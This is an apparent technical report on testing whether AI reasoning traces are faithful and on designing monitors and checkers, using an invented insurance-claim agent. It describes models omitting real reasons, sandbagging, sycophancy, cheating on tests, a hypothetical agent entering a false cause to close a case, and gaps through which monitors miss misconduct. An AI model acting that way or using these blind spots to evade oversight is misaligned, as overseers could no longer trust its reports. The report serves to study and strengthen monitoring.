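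For truncation, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time. They then plotted how often this matched the original answer against the share of the reasoning the model had seen. The area above that curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and grows as the model relies more on the later text. For editing, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered text, calculating 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose 4.67% when it found that 6% was not an option.

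| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, truncation | Area, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the final answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA and in fewer than 10% on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, the model relied heavily on its reasoning but its accuracy barely improved, so reliance on the reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning helps.

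Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways in which reasoning could mislead. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering immediately, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with. They also reworded the opening part of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, since the last sentences usually state the answer. The rewording made almost no difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. The result with dots may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models trained to use filler tokens used them to solve problems they had previously failed.

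On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, reliance on the text fell as models grew and as the sums became easier, probably because a more capable model can find the answer without writing anything down. The insurance agent's individual inferences are easy for a current model, so a high score on hard mathematics would be weak evidence that the agent relies on what it writes at steps 5 to 9.

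An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. The agent might see immediately that 14 April falls within the policy period and then write that down. Removing the sentence wouldn't change the answer, even though it states the real reason. An answer can also survive an edit because the model notices the mistake and silently corrects it, or has another route to the same conclusion. Barez and colleagues add that an altered passage may be unlike anything the model would write, in which case its reaction is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Macar and colleagues found that models largely ignored handwritten insertions, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

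### When the tests disagree

A trace can fail the hint test and pass others. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A transformer processes many influences in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful in every setting. Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the same traces. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also retrained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step at a time. In at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could test this way, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer.

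They next measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the question with the hint and *c*<sub>h</sub> the reasoning written after seeing the hint. If *p*<sub>h</sub> is the probability of the hinted answer, and the averages run over all questions, then

direct effect = average of *p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*, *c*)

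indirect effect = average of *p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*, *c*)

The tester measures a hint's direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it, and its indirect effect by removing the hint but inserting the reasoning it produced. When the hint quoted a professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The reasoning therefore had some influence on the answers, which counts against the view that such reasoning has no effect. But it never acknowledged the professor, so a person reading it couldn't have discovered the professor's influence.

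Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces disclosed the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 90% at *k* = 16. If every question had the same chance of disclosure, a rate of only 13% per trace would produce that figure. An auditor who has only the one trace behind a real decision would then find the hint about one time in eight. The model that judged disclosure was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the disclosures it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and with unlearning on traces that contained no words from the hint, and got similar results.

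The disagreement would be easier to settle if testers knew what steps the model had taken. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva try to make this possible in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026). Their benchmark, BonaFide, includes problems with so few routes to the solution that testers can infer the model's steps from a correct answer. In one, the model must count the steps it takes to get from 22 to 1 by halving even numbers and replacing each odd number with three times itself plus one. A model that works out the correct answer, 15, must have gone through 11, 34, 17 and the rest of the sequence. Testers can then compare a measure's result with the known steps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that current measures fail this comparison. However, a model that remembers the answer may skip the steps. The approach also suits only problems whose solutions people can list in advance,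 and few real decisions are that constrained; for example, nobody could list every route by which an agent might come to accept an insurance claim.

### Missing causes in reasoning that the model needs

Most of the failures so far involve questions the model could answer without writing anything. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this explains the failures, because a model that has already found its answer can write any justification for it. When they gave models tasks that required written reasoning, monitors caught all or nearly all of what they were meant to detect. This explanation fits the argument in the first section that long computations must pass through the text.

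Bürger and colleagues tested this explanation and found exceptions. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and their main task was to diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. To measure a fact's influence, they deleted the sentence containing it and compared the rates of correct diagnosis with and without the sentence over at least 1,000 traces. They counted a case only if the model's chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning was below 1% and including the fact raised the rate with reasoning by more than eight percentage points. Another model classified each trace as actively using the fact or merely repeating it. Its labels matched the researchers' at least 93% of the time on the 498 they checked by hand.

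In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. On a second task with 48 possible illnesses, it also left out much of the influence of sex and age.

A model might need its reasoning for one part of a task and still factor in the patient's sex separately at the end. Bürger and colleagues checked this by finding the point in each trace where the model settled on a diagnosis. They kept the reasoning up to that point fixed, added the missing fact, and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps. The tone of a policyholder's letter could similarly make the insurance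 agent a little more generous each time it interprets the policy, without the reasoning ever mentioning the tone.

To reconcile these results with those of Emmons and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues distinguish several degrees to which a model may need its reasoning. It may need the reasoning to reach the answer, or to process the particular fact that the monitor is meant to detect. At the highest degree, it must devote many consecutive passes through the network mainly to that fact. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable only at this degree, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a monitor should more easily catch an agent that plans an elaborate fraud than one that slightly favours some claimants.

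Their evidence comes from harmless influences in models of at most 31 billion parameters, and from cases they selected because one fact had a large effect. They also assume that a fact with such an effect is important enough for the model to mention. Because their method can't show that a fact had no influence, a model could get a perfect score by claiming that everything in the file influenced it. Still, the results are enough to reject the rule that monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning whenever the model needs that reasoning.

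### Whether a check needs faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues hold that a trace can't explain a decision unless its steps helped cause the decision. They require an explanation to be sound, to include all the relevant causes, and to consist of statements that affect the conclusion. If replacing a statement with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer, the statement was irrelevant. They give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it combined a rough estimate with remembered sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying digits from column to column, which it hadn't used. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using written reasoning, but to verify it with causal tests before relying on it as an explanation.

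The opposing position is that a monitor can do its job without a complete account of the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2026) counts reasoning as monitorable if the text contains enough evidence of the one property the monitor is looking for, whatever else the model leaves out. Baker et al. (2025) found that monitors reading the chain of thought reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for hard planning. It argues that most safety analyses don't need a complete record of the model's thinking, and METR's experiments suggest that developers can learn enough from the scratchpad to monitor models in practice.

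Passing a faithfulness test doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work. Young reports that Meek and colleagues found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors from its reasoning.

Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear which of the four questions a check has to answer. Whether a result is correct or meets the stated constraints doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so neither side's argument matters much for those questions. Unfaithful reasoning can even help answer them. Barez and colleagues describe this view, though they don't share it, with the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar patients and then defends it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use that defence to check whether the diagnosis is right. They object that the doctor may also come to trust the model's reasons and overlook a bias in how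 it really decides.

Baker, Guan and their colleagues focus mainly on misconduct, and their position is strongest when the misconduct is an act, such as editing a test or paying the wrong account. Other misconduct depends on motive. An agent that enters "burst pipe" by mistake makes the same entry as one that does so to close the case, so the monitor needs the real reason to appear in the trace. The trace need not be completely faithful, but in the thyroid cases the real reason was missing. An admission in the trace is therefore good evidence of misconduct, but a trace without one is only weak evidence of innocence.

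Barez and colleagues' position matters most for the fourth question, why the agent decided as it did. When the policyholder complains about the furniture, the trace shows that the agent wrote down a limit of €2,000 at step 11, but not that the limit determined the payment. The insurer can test this by changing the limit to €1,000 in a copy of the policy and running the same version of the agent several times. If the payment falls from €7,700 to €6,700 each time, the limit does affect the payment, and the insurer can conclude this without relying on the trace. It can test the effect of the letter's tone by substituting a neutral letter that states the same facts. That test needs many more runs, because tone would probably change the decision only some of the time.

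## Choosing a checker and estimating its errors

The plan for the insurer's five checks left open whether "a model or a person" would give the verdict after step 9. The choice of checker depends on which steps it can judge, what each verdict costs, and how often the checker misses a bad step or flags a good one.

### Six kinds of checker

The table shows tendencies only, because the same checker can do well on algebra and badly on insurance policies.

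| Checker | What it can judge | Cost and speed | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program or constraint solver | Sums, dates, account numbers and rules written as code | Usually a fraction of a second, almost free once written | A correct sum based on a wrong figure | A good step that breaks a rule someone coded too strictly |
| Proof tool | Steps in a formal language | Often seconds, but translating the step costs more | A valid proof of a mistranslated claim | A sound step with details left out |
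| Process reward model | Steps like those in its training data | One run of a model, often a small one | A kind of error absent from its training | A correct step in an unusual style |
| Language-model judge | Almost any step in prose | Seconds, at up to the price of the step itself | A plausible error that the judge would also make | A correct step that it misreads |
| Activation probe | One property in one model | Almost free and immediate | Misconduct unlike its training examples | Innocent text about the same subject |
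| Person | Anything within their expertise | Minutes or hours, at the highest price | An error deep in a long trace | A correct step they can't follow |

Programs suit any test that can be stated exactly. A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or establishes that none exist. A proof tool such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from stated premises by fixed rules, so it almost never approves an invalid inference. However, a person or model must first translate the prose into the tool's formal language. This can work well in mathematics, but an insurance policy's wording on "gradual deterioration" has no agreed formal version.

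A process reward model is trained to score each reasoning step, while a judge is a general-purpose model given the trace and instructions. Judges have broad coverage, but they can use many tokens. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, found that a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra used 0.874 times as many tokens as the step it checked. Judges can also miss many errors. The jury in Li and colleagues' study had a miss rate of 88% if only the label "incorrect" counts as a rejection.

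An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal numerical states as input instead of its text. It can flag a problem even when the trace leaves out the model's real reason. But it needs access to those states, which customers of a closed model usually don't have, and it produces a score without an explanation that a reviewer could examine.

### How a checker learns which steps are valid

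Process reward models learn from labelled steps. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, work out mathematically how many mistakes a checker makes while learning this way. In their setting, the checker is given a problem and a trace, and predicts which step is the first faulty one, or that none is. A step is faulty if it doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those are correct. An expert then gives the correct verdict, and the checker updates. If the checker picks a step after the first faulty one, it has missed an error, and if it picks a step before it, it has raised a false alarm.

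Suppose the checker starts with *H* candidate rules for telling good steps from bad, one of which always agrees with the expert. It can follow the majority of the rules that have matched every expert label so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the checker makes at most log₂ *H* mistakes. A more cautious checker accepts a step only if all the remaining rules accept it. It never misses a bad step, because the perfect rule always remains, but each false alarm may eliminate only one rule, so it can make up to *H* − 1 mistakes. With 1,024 rules, the majority checker makes at most 10 mistakes and the cautious one up to 1,023.

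A designer can also choose a point in between by allowing the checker *k* misses. Balcan and colleagues show that the total number of mistakes then need not exceed the largest *M* for which

C(*M*, 0) + C(*M*, 1) + … + C(*M*, *k* + 1) ≤ *H*

where C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *M*. For 1,024 rules, allowing one miss lowers the limit from 1,023 to 44, and allowing two lowers it to 18. Refusing to tolerate any misses can therefore cost a great many false alarms. Some problems are easier than this worst case. If the unknown rules are just a list of permitted moves in a puzzle, a cautious checker can start with an empty list and add a move each time the expert corrects a false alarm. It then can't raise more false alarms than there are permitted moves.

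Such a checker can greatly improve a weak model. A model with a 50% chance of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning would complete 16 steps correctly only once in 65,536 attempts, on average. Balcan and colleagues have the model retry each step until the checker accepts one. If no attempt passes within a set number of tries, the model outputs "I don't know". With enough training problems, they can put a bound on the rate of wrong traces that depends on the checker's misses. If the checker never misses an error, no wrong trace gets through, and false alarms only lead to more "I don't know" answers.

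The checker also needs to train on runs in which it gives the verdicts itself. When a checker rejects a correct step, the model may respond with an error it would not otherwise make. Runs supervised by a perfect expert don't contain such errors, because the expert never rejects a correct step. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a checker trained only on the expert's runs either rejects a substantial share of good work or accepts wrong traces at a rate of at least the order of *d*/*N*. Here *N* is the number of training runs and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible checking rules is. Training the checker on its own runs lowers that rate to roughly 1/*N*.

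These guarantees assume that one candidate rule is perfect and that the expert is never wrong. The limits on mistakes are also far too loose for a large network. A checker the size of the one in SAFE, with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so the majority argument limits it only to 128 billion mistakes. SAFE's checker was useful after a few thousand examples of good and bad steps. A designer can use the theory to decide how to train a checker, but has to measure the checker's error rates.

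### How an imperfect check changes the result

The insurer mainly wants to know how often a whole claim will go wrong. Zhao and colleagues derive this from the error rates on single steps. Let *ε* be the chance that the model gets a step wrong, *m* the checker's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. Each attempt at a step goes through *t* checks, and the model tries again unless all of them accept it. An attempt can end in three ways:

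- The step is right and every check accepts it, with probability *A* = (1 − *ε*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>.
- The step is wrong and every check accepts it, with probability *B* = *εm*<sup>*t*</sup>.
- At least one check rejects the step, with probability 1 − *A* − *B*.

The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore *q* = *B*/(*A* + *B*), and a chain of *n* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Each accepted step takes 1/(*A* + *B*) attempts on average. If a check takes *c* model calls, the chain takes *n*(1 + *tc*)/(*A* + *B*) calls.

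Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 16 digits. Astra got 4.9% of the steps wrong (*ε*), and a check took the equivalent of 0.874 model calls (*c*). Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. These two rates are invented, and the results in the table were calculated for this report from the theorem, not measured. With one check, *A* is 0.951 × 0.95 = 0.9035 and *B* is 0.049 × 0.10 = 0.0049, so *q* is 0.0049/0.9084, or 0.54%.

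| Checks per step | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chains that fail | Cost in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 55.2% | 16.0 |
| 1 | 0.54% | 8.3% | 33.0 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.9% | 51.2 |

In practice, Astra completed 51 of 100 chains without checks, which is close to the unchecked figure. The first check adds about 17 calls per chain and prevents 47 failures per 100 chains, while the second adds about 18 more calls and prevents another 7 failures.

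Misses raise the failure rate more than false alarms do. With one check, halving the miss rate to 5% lowers the failure rate from 8.3% to 4.2%. Halving the false-alarm rate lowers it only to 8.1% and saves less than one call. Frequent false alarms still increase failures, because every retry gives the model another chance to make an error that the checker misses. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, the failure rate rises to 11% and the number of calls to 45.

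A check reduces errors only if the checker accepts wrong steps less often than right ones (*m* < 1 − *f*). A judge with the jury's 88% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate barely meets this condition. It would lower the failure rate from 55% to 53% while doubling the cost.

The theorem assumes that each retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of error. But Zhao and colleagues found that Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in the chains. In the extreme case, 4.9% of steps would be ones the model always gets wrong. It would then repeat each mistake until the checker missed it, and 55% of chains would fail, the same share as without checks. If the model instead passed the step to a person after three rejections, about 19% would fail. Passing it on after the first rejection would lower this to about 8%, but the person would review about 1.5 steps per chain instead of 0.6.

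### When two checkers share a blind spot

The result for two checks also assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. In practice, some wrong steps are harder to detect than others. Let *V* be the chance that a checker accepts a particular wrong step. The miss rate is the average of *V*. If the second checker is as likely as the first to accept each particular step, the chance that both miss a wrong step is the average of *V*², which equals

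(average of *V*)² + variance of *V*

If *V* is 10% for every wrong step, its variance is zero and 1% of wrong steps get past both checkers. If both checkers instead always accept the same 10% of wrong steps and always reject the rest, the variance is 0.09 and 10% get past both. In that case, 8.7% of chains fail with two checks per step, slightly more than the 8.3% with a single check, and the procedure still takes about 51 calls. The second check catches no additional errors, and its false alarms cause more retries. If only half of each checker's misses come from wrong steps that both always accept, 4.7% of chains fail.

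Models from one developer may well miss the same errors, which may be why all three OpenAI models on Li and colleagues' jury accepted the same false analysis. A second checker is more useful if it works from different evidence. The insurer's program does this after step 13, when it takes its figures from the documents instead of the agent's text. The insurer should therefore measure how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches.

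### Measuring misses and false alarms

To estimate a checker's error rates, someone has to label a sample of steps as good or bad and compare the labels with the checker's verdicts. The sample must include steps that the checker accepted, because reviewers who see only rejected steps will never find the bad steps that it missed.

Measuring a checker's miss rate takes a much larger sample than measuring its false-alarm rate, because most steps are good. At Astra's error rate, 1,000 steps would contain about 49 bad ones, and a checker with a 10% miss rate would miss about five of them. The 95% confidence interval for five misses in 49 is 4% to 22%. So even after labelling 1,000 steps, the insurer would know only that, with one check per step, between 4% and 17% of chains fail.

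Planting errors in good traces is a quick way to get more bad steps, but Zhao and colleagues found that the checker treated planted errors differently from errors Astra had made itself. An insurer that uses planted errors should therefore compare the checker's results on them with its results on at least some natural errors. It can find more natural errors by sampling the kinds of claim that the agent most often gets wrong.

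### When to ask the expensive checker

An insurer can use a cheap checker for most steps and keep an expensive one for the doubtful cases. OpenAI's internal monitoring works similarly, paging a person when necessary. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a policy that runs a weak, cheap checker on every step and then accepts the step, rejects it, or asks a strong, expensive checker. They treat the expensive checker's verdict as correct.

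The quick checker gives each step a score *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that steps with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Let the penalty be 1 for running the thorough check, *L* for accepting a wrong step and *R* for rejecting a correct one. The expected penalty is then *L*(1 − *w*) for accepting a step, *Rw* for rejecting it, and 1 for running the thorough check. The best policy minimizes this penalty by rejecting the step if *w* is below 1/*R*, accepting it if *w* is above 1 − 1/*L*, and running the thorough check in between.

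For the check after step 9, suppose paying an uncovered claim costs as much as 50 human reviews, and wrongly rejecting a correct finding costs as much as four. The insurer should reject findings with scores below 0.25, accept those above 0.98, and send the rest to a person. At a score of 0.9, accepting would cost as much as 5 reviews on average and rejecting as much as 3.6, so it is cheaper to have a person review the finding.

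Calibrated scores can still be useless. If 95% of steps are right, a checker that gives every step 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right steps from wrong ones. The checker that uses less compute also needs what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. In their tests on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were on average 0.467 away from 0.5 for the easiest problems they used and 0.358 away for the hardest.

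Scores are often badly calibrated, and the mix of cases can change over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that learns the thresholds during use. The user sets a target miss rate *α* and a target false-alarm rate *β*. For each step, the algorithm does the following.

1. It gets a score from the cheap checker.
2. If the score lies between the two thresholds, it asks the expensive checker.
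3. If the score lies outside them, it usually accepts or rejects the step at once, but with a small probability *p* it asks the expensive checker anyway.
4. If the expensive checker finds that the step is bad, the software adjusts the acceptance threshold. It raises the threshold by *η*(1 − *α*)/*p* if the score was above it, and otherwise lowers it by *ηα*/*p*. Here *η* controls the size of the adjustments, and *p* is 1 if the software was certain to ask. After a good step, it adjusts the rejection threshold in a similar way, using *β*.

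The increases and decreases balance when a share *α* of bad steps scores above the acceptance threshold. Dividing by *p* corrects for how rarely the expensive checker reviews the confident cases, so a step reviewed with a 1 in 20 chance counts 20 times. Without the random reviews, a cheap checker that gave high scores to bad steps would let them all through, and the software would have no evidence that anything was wrong.

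Kiyani and colleagues prove a limit on the errors without any assumptions about the model, the tasks or the quality of the cheap checker. After *N* bad steps, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the miss rate is no higher than *α* plus

(1 + 2*η*/*p*)/(*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/(*Np*)) + ln(4/*δ*)/(3*Np*)

where *p* is now the smallest probability of a random review. The same limit holds for false alarms, with *β* in place of *α* and *N* counting good steps. The extra term shrinks slowly. With a target of 5%, random reviews of 10% of confident cases, *η* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05, the guaranteed limit after 10,000 bad steps is still about 15%. At Astra's error rate, reaching 10,000 bad steps would take about 204,000 steps.

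The algorithm did much better than this in experiments. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4% on MATH and on small Sudoku puzzles. However, Kiyani and colleagues used different adjustment sizes for different tasks, so a new user may need to tune the size to match these results. In the Sudoku tests, the software checked each digit as the model proposed it.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
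|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Expensive checker at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With both targets at 1%, the policy kept most of the benefit of the stronger checker with 46% fewer calls to it. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the weaker checker's scores were less decisive. On those problems, the policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 calls to the stronger checker per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 calls when the stronger checker was used every time.

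The guarantee covers only the average over all steps, because the policy uses only the score. If wrong findings about exclusions make up a tenth of all bad steps, the insurer could miss half of them and still have an overall miss rate of 5%, as long as it catches all the other errors. Separate thresholds for exclusions would control the miss rate for exclusions directly. But the software would then have only a tenth as many bad steps to learn from, so the insurer would need more random reviews of exclusions to get equally reliable thresholds.

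## Measuring what a monitor can detect

If the insurance agent enters "burst pipe" at step 7 just to close the case, the only evidence may be in its reasoning. To measure how often a monitor catches this kind of misconduct, testers need cases where they already know what the model did.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents a way to produce such cases, which the company developed for the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The method uses 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. An environment is a collection of similar tasks, such as health questions or coding problems. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The testers then compare the monitor's answer with what they know the first model did.

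### How the testers know the right verdict

| Test | Source of the right verdict | Question for the monitor | In the insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The testers change the input and compare the model's answers with and without the change | Did the change influence the answer? | Did a colleague's opinion decide the cause at step 7? |
| Process | Experts list the few ways to solve the problem | Which steps did the model take? | Did the agent apply the furniture limit on its way to €7,700? |
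| Outcome-property | A grader examines what the model produced | Does the result have a certain property? | Did the agent pay an account that isn't on file? |

An intervention test adds a monitor to a hint experiment to test whether the monitor detects why a model's behaviour changed. An outcome-property test can use a coding task in which a grader reliably determines whether the model cheated to pass. Some tests in the suite involve no misconduct, while the others cover sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias, and misbehaviour such as cheating and lying.

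The testers also vary what the monitor can see. All three versions get the task. One also gets the chain of thought, another gets the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third gets everything. Comparing the three shows how much reading the reasoning adds to watching the actions.

A monitor can fail because the text lacks the evidence or because it can't interpret evidence that is there. It doesn't need a complete account of the reasoning, though. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The model's written reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it.

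### Scoring a monitor

The score multiplies the true positive rate, which is the share of bad traces that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate, which is the share of good traces that it passes. In terms of the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f* from the previous section,

score = (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)

A monitor that flags 80% of bad traces and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. OpenAI calls this score g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the geometric mean for some tests. The same monitor would score 0.87 on that measure, so readers have to square those figures before comparing them with g-mean² scores.

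A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. One that ignores the trace and flags a random share *r* of cases scores *r*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *r* is one half. A monitor that flags few traces can score below 0.25 and still be useful. For example, one that flags 20% of bad traces and 1% of good ones scores 0.198, but it flags bad traces at 20 times the rate of good ones.

F1 is a more familiar measure. It combines the true positive rate with precision, which is the share of flagged traces that contain misconduct. Precision depends on how common misconduct is, so F1 does too. The following invented figures are for the 0.76 monitor on 10,000 traces.

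| Bad traces | Bad traces flagged | Good traces flagged | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

If a developer trains a model to misbehave less often, F1 falls even though the monitor recognises misconduct as well as before. A reader could mistake an improvement in the model for a loss of monitorability. G-mean² avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much work the alarms create. In the last row, 495 of the 575 alarms are false. A monitor that flags 95% of bad traces and passes 80% of good ones also scores 0.76 but would raise 1,980 false alarms. An insurer choosing a monitor therefore needs both rates and an estimate of how often its agent misbehaves.

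### Allowing for chance in intervention tests

In an intervention test, the testers know whether they added a hint, but not whether it caused any particular answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction as the insurer's hint test to the share of answers that the monitor flags, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags everything would get the maximum score on this figure alone, which is a good reason to multiply it by the true negative rate as well.

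*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a higher corrected rate doesn't necessarily mean the monitor has become better at detecting answers the intervention caused. In the insurer's invented test, the hint caused about 200 of the 240 changed answers. A monitor that flags 60 of the 240 has a corrected rate of 30%, and if the hint caused all 60, its true detection rate is also 30%. Suppose it flags 90 after an update to the agent. The corrected rate rises to 45%, but as many as 40 of those 90 answers may have changed by chance. The monitor would then have found only 50 of the 200 answers the hint caused, so its true detection rate could have fallen to 25%.

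Chance also affects which problems enter the score. Guan and colleagues ran the model 30 times on each problem with the intervention and 30 times without it. At first they kept every problem on which the target answer was more common with the intervention. But suppose a hint has no effect, and the agent names a blocked drain in about 10% of runs either way. It could easily do so in four of the 30 runs with the hint and two of the 30 without. The hint would then seem to have caused half of the blocked-drain answers in the runs with the hint, and the monitor's score would fall because it didn't detect an influence that doesn't exist.

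Keeping only the problems with large measured effects doesn't solve this, because some of those effects are large by luck, and the same lucky runs then go into the score. Guan and colleagues therefore use separate runs to select a problem and to score it:

1. They randomly assign 60% of the runs to selection, which makes 18 with the intervention and 18 without, and keep the rest for scoring.
2. They keep the problem if the difference between the two rates in the selection runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
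3. They calculate the score from the scoring runs, provided that the difference is positive there too.
4. They report no result for an evaluation if fewer than 10% of its problems show a detectable effect.

For process and outcome-property tests, they require at least three cases in which the property is present.

This method overturned one of Guan and colleagues' own results. Monitorability had seemed to drop during a long training run in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). With the new method, too few problems qualified from about training step 600 onwards. Guan and colleagues also read samples from before and after the apparent drop, and concluded that many of the later wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so there was no sandbagging in them for the monitor to detect.

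The method favours strong influences. If the agent never names the hinted cause without the hint, the problem qualifies only if the agent names that cause in at least four of the 18 selection runs with the hint. An influence that changes the answer 5% of the time would meet this condition only about once in 90 attempts. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about weak influences, such as the tone of a policyholder's letter.

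### What the tests found in 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, although scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect sycophantic reasoning. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitors also gained more from reasoning longer when they could read the chain of thought.

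OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early in training and then changed little, but the company warned that two runs couldn't rule out a decline at larger scales.

A developer can also increase monitorability by using more computation. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared them at equal capability. In general, it could gain a good deal of monitorability and lose a little capability by replacing a larger model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length. OpenAI calls the lost capability and extra computation the monitorability tax.

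This comparison ignores waiting time, which would matter less to the insurer than to a company running a live chat service. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's result didn't fit the pattern of the others, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its magnitude. The capability tests covered only mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects used in training, so the insurer would have to repeat the comparison on its own claims.

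Follow-up questions take less compute because an observer can reserve them for doubtful cases. After the model had answered, OpenAI kept the whole exchange in its context and asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor then read the chain of thought that the model wrote in response. This improved monitorability most when the original reasoning was short, and repeating the question improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies.

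OpenAI calls these results preliminary and tried only a few forms of question. A denial is weak evidence, since a model can misdescribe its own reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the addition example.

### How well models can control their chain of thought

Most of these tests measure what a model reveals when nobody has asked it to hide anything, so their results might not hold for a model that can reshape its chain of thought at will. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, measures this ability, which researchers call controllability. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lower case. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction, and a lower score is better for monitoring.

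The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in the first results, from March 2026, most of the models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, although they controlled their final answers in 38% to 69% of cases. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, acknowledged the mistake and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by no more than four percentage points.

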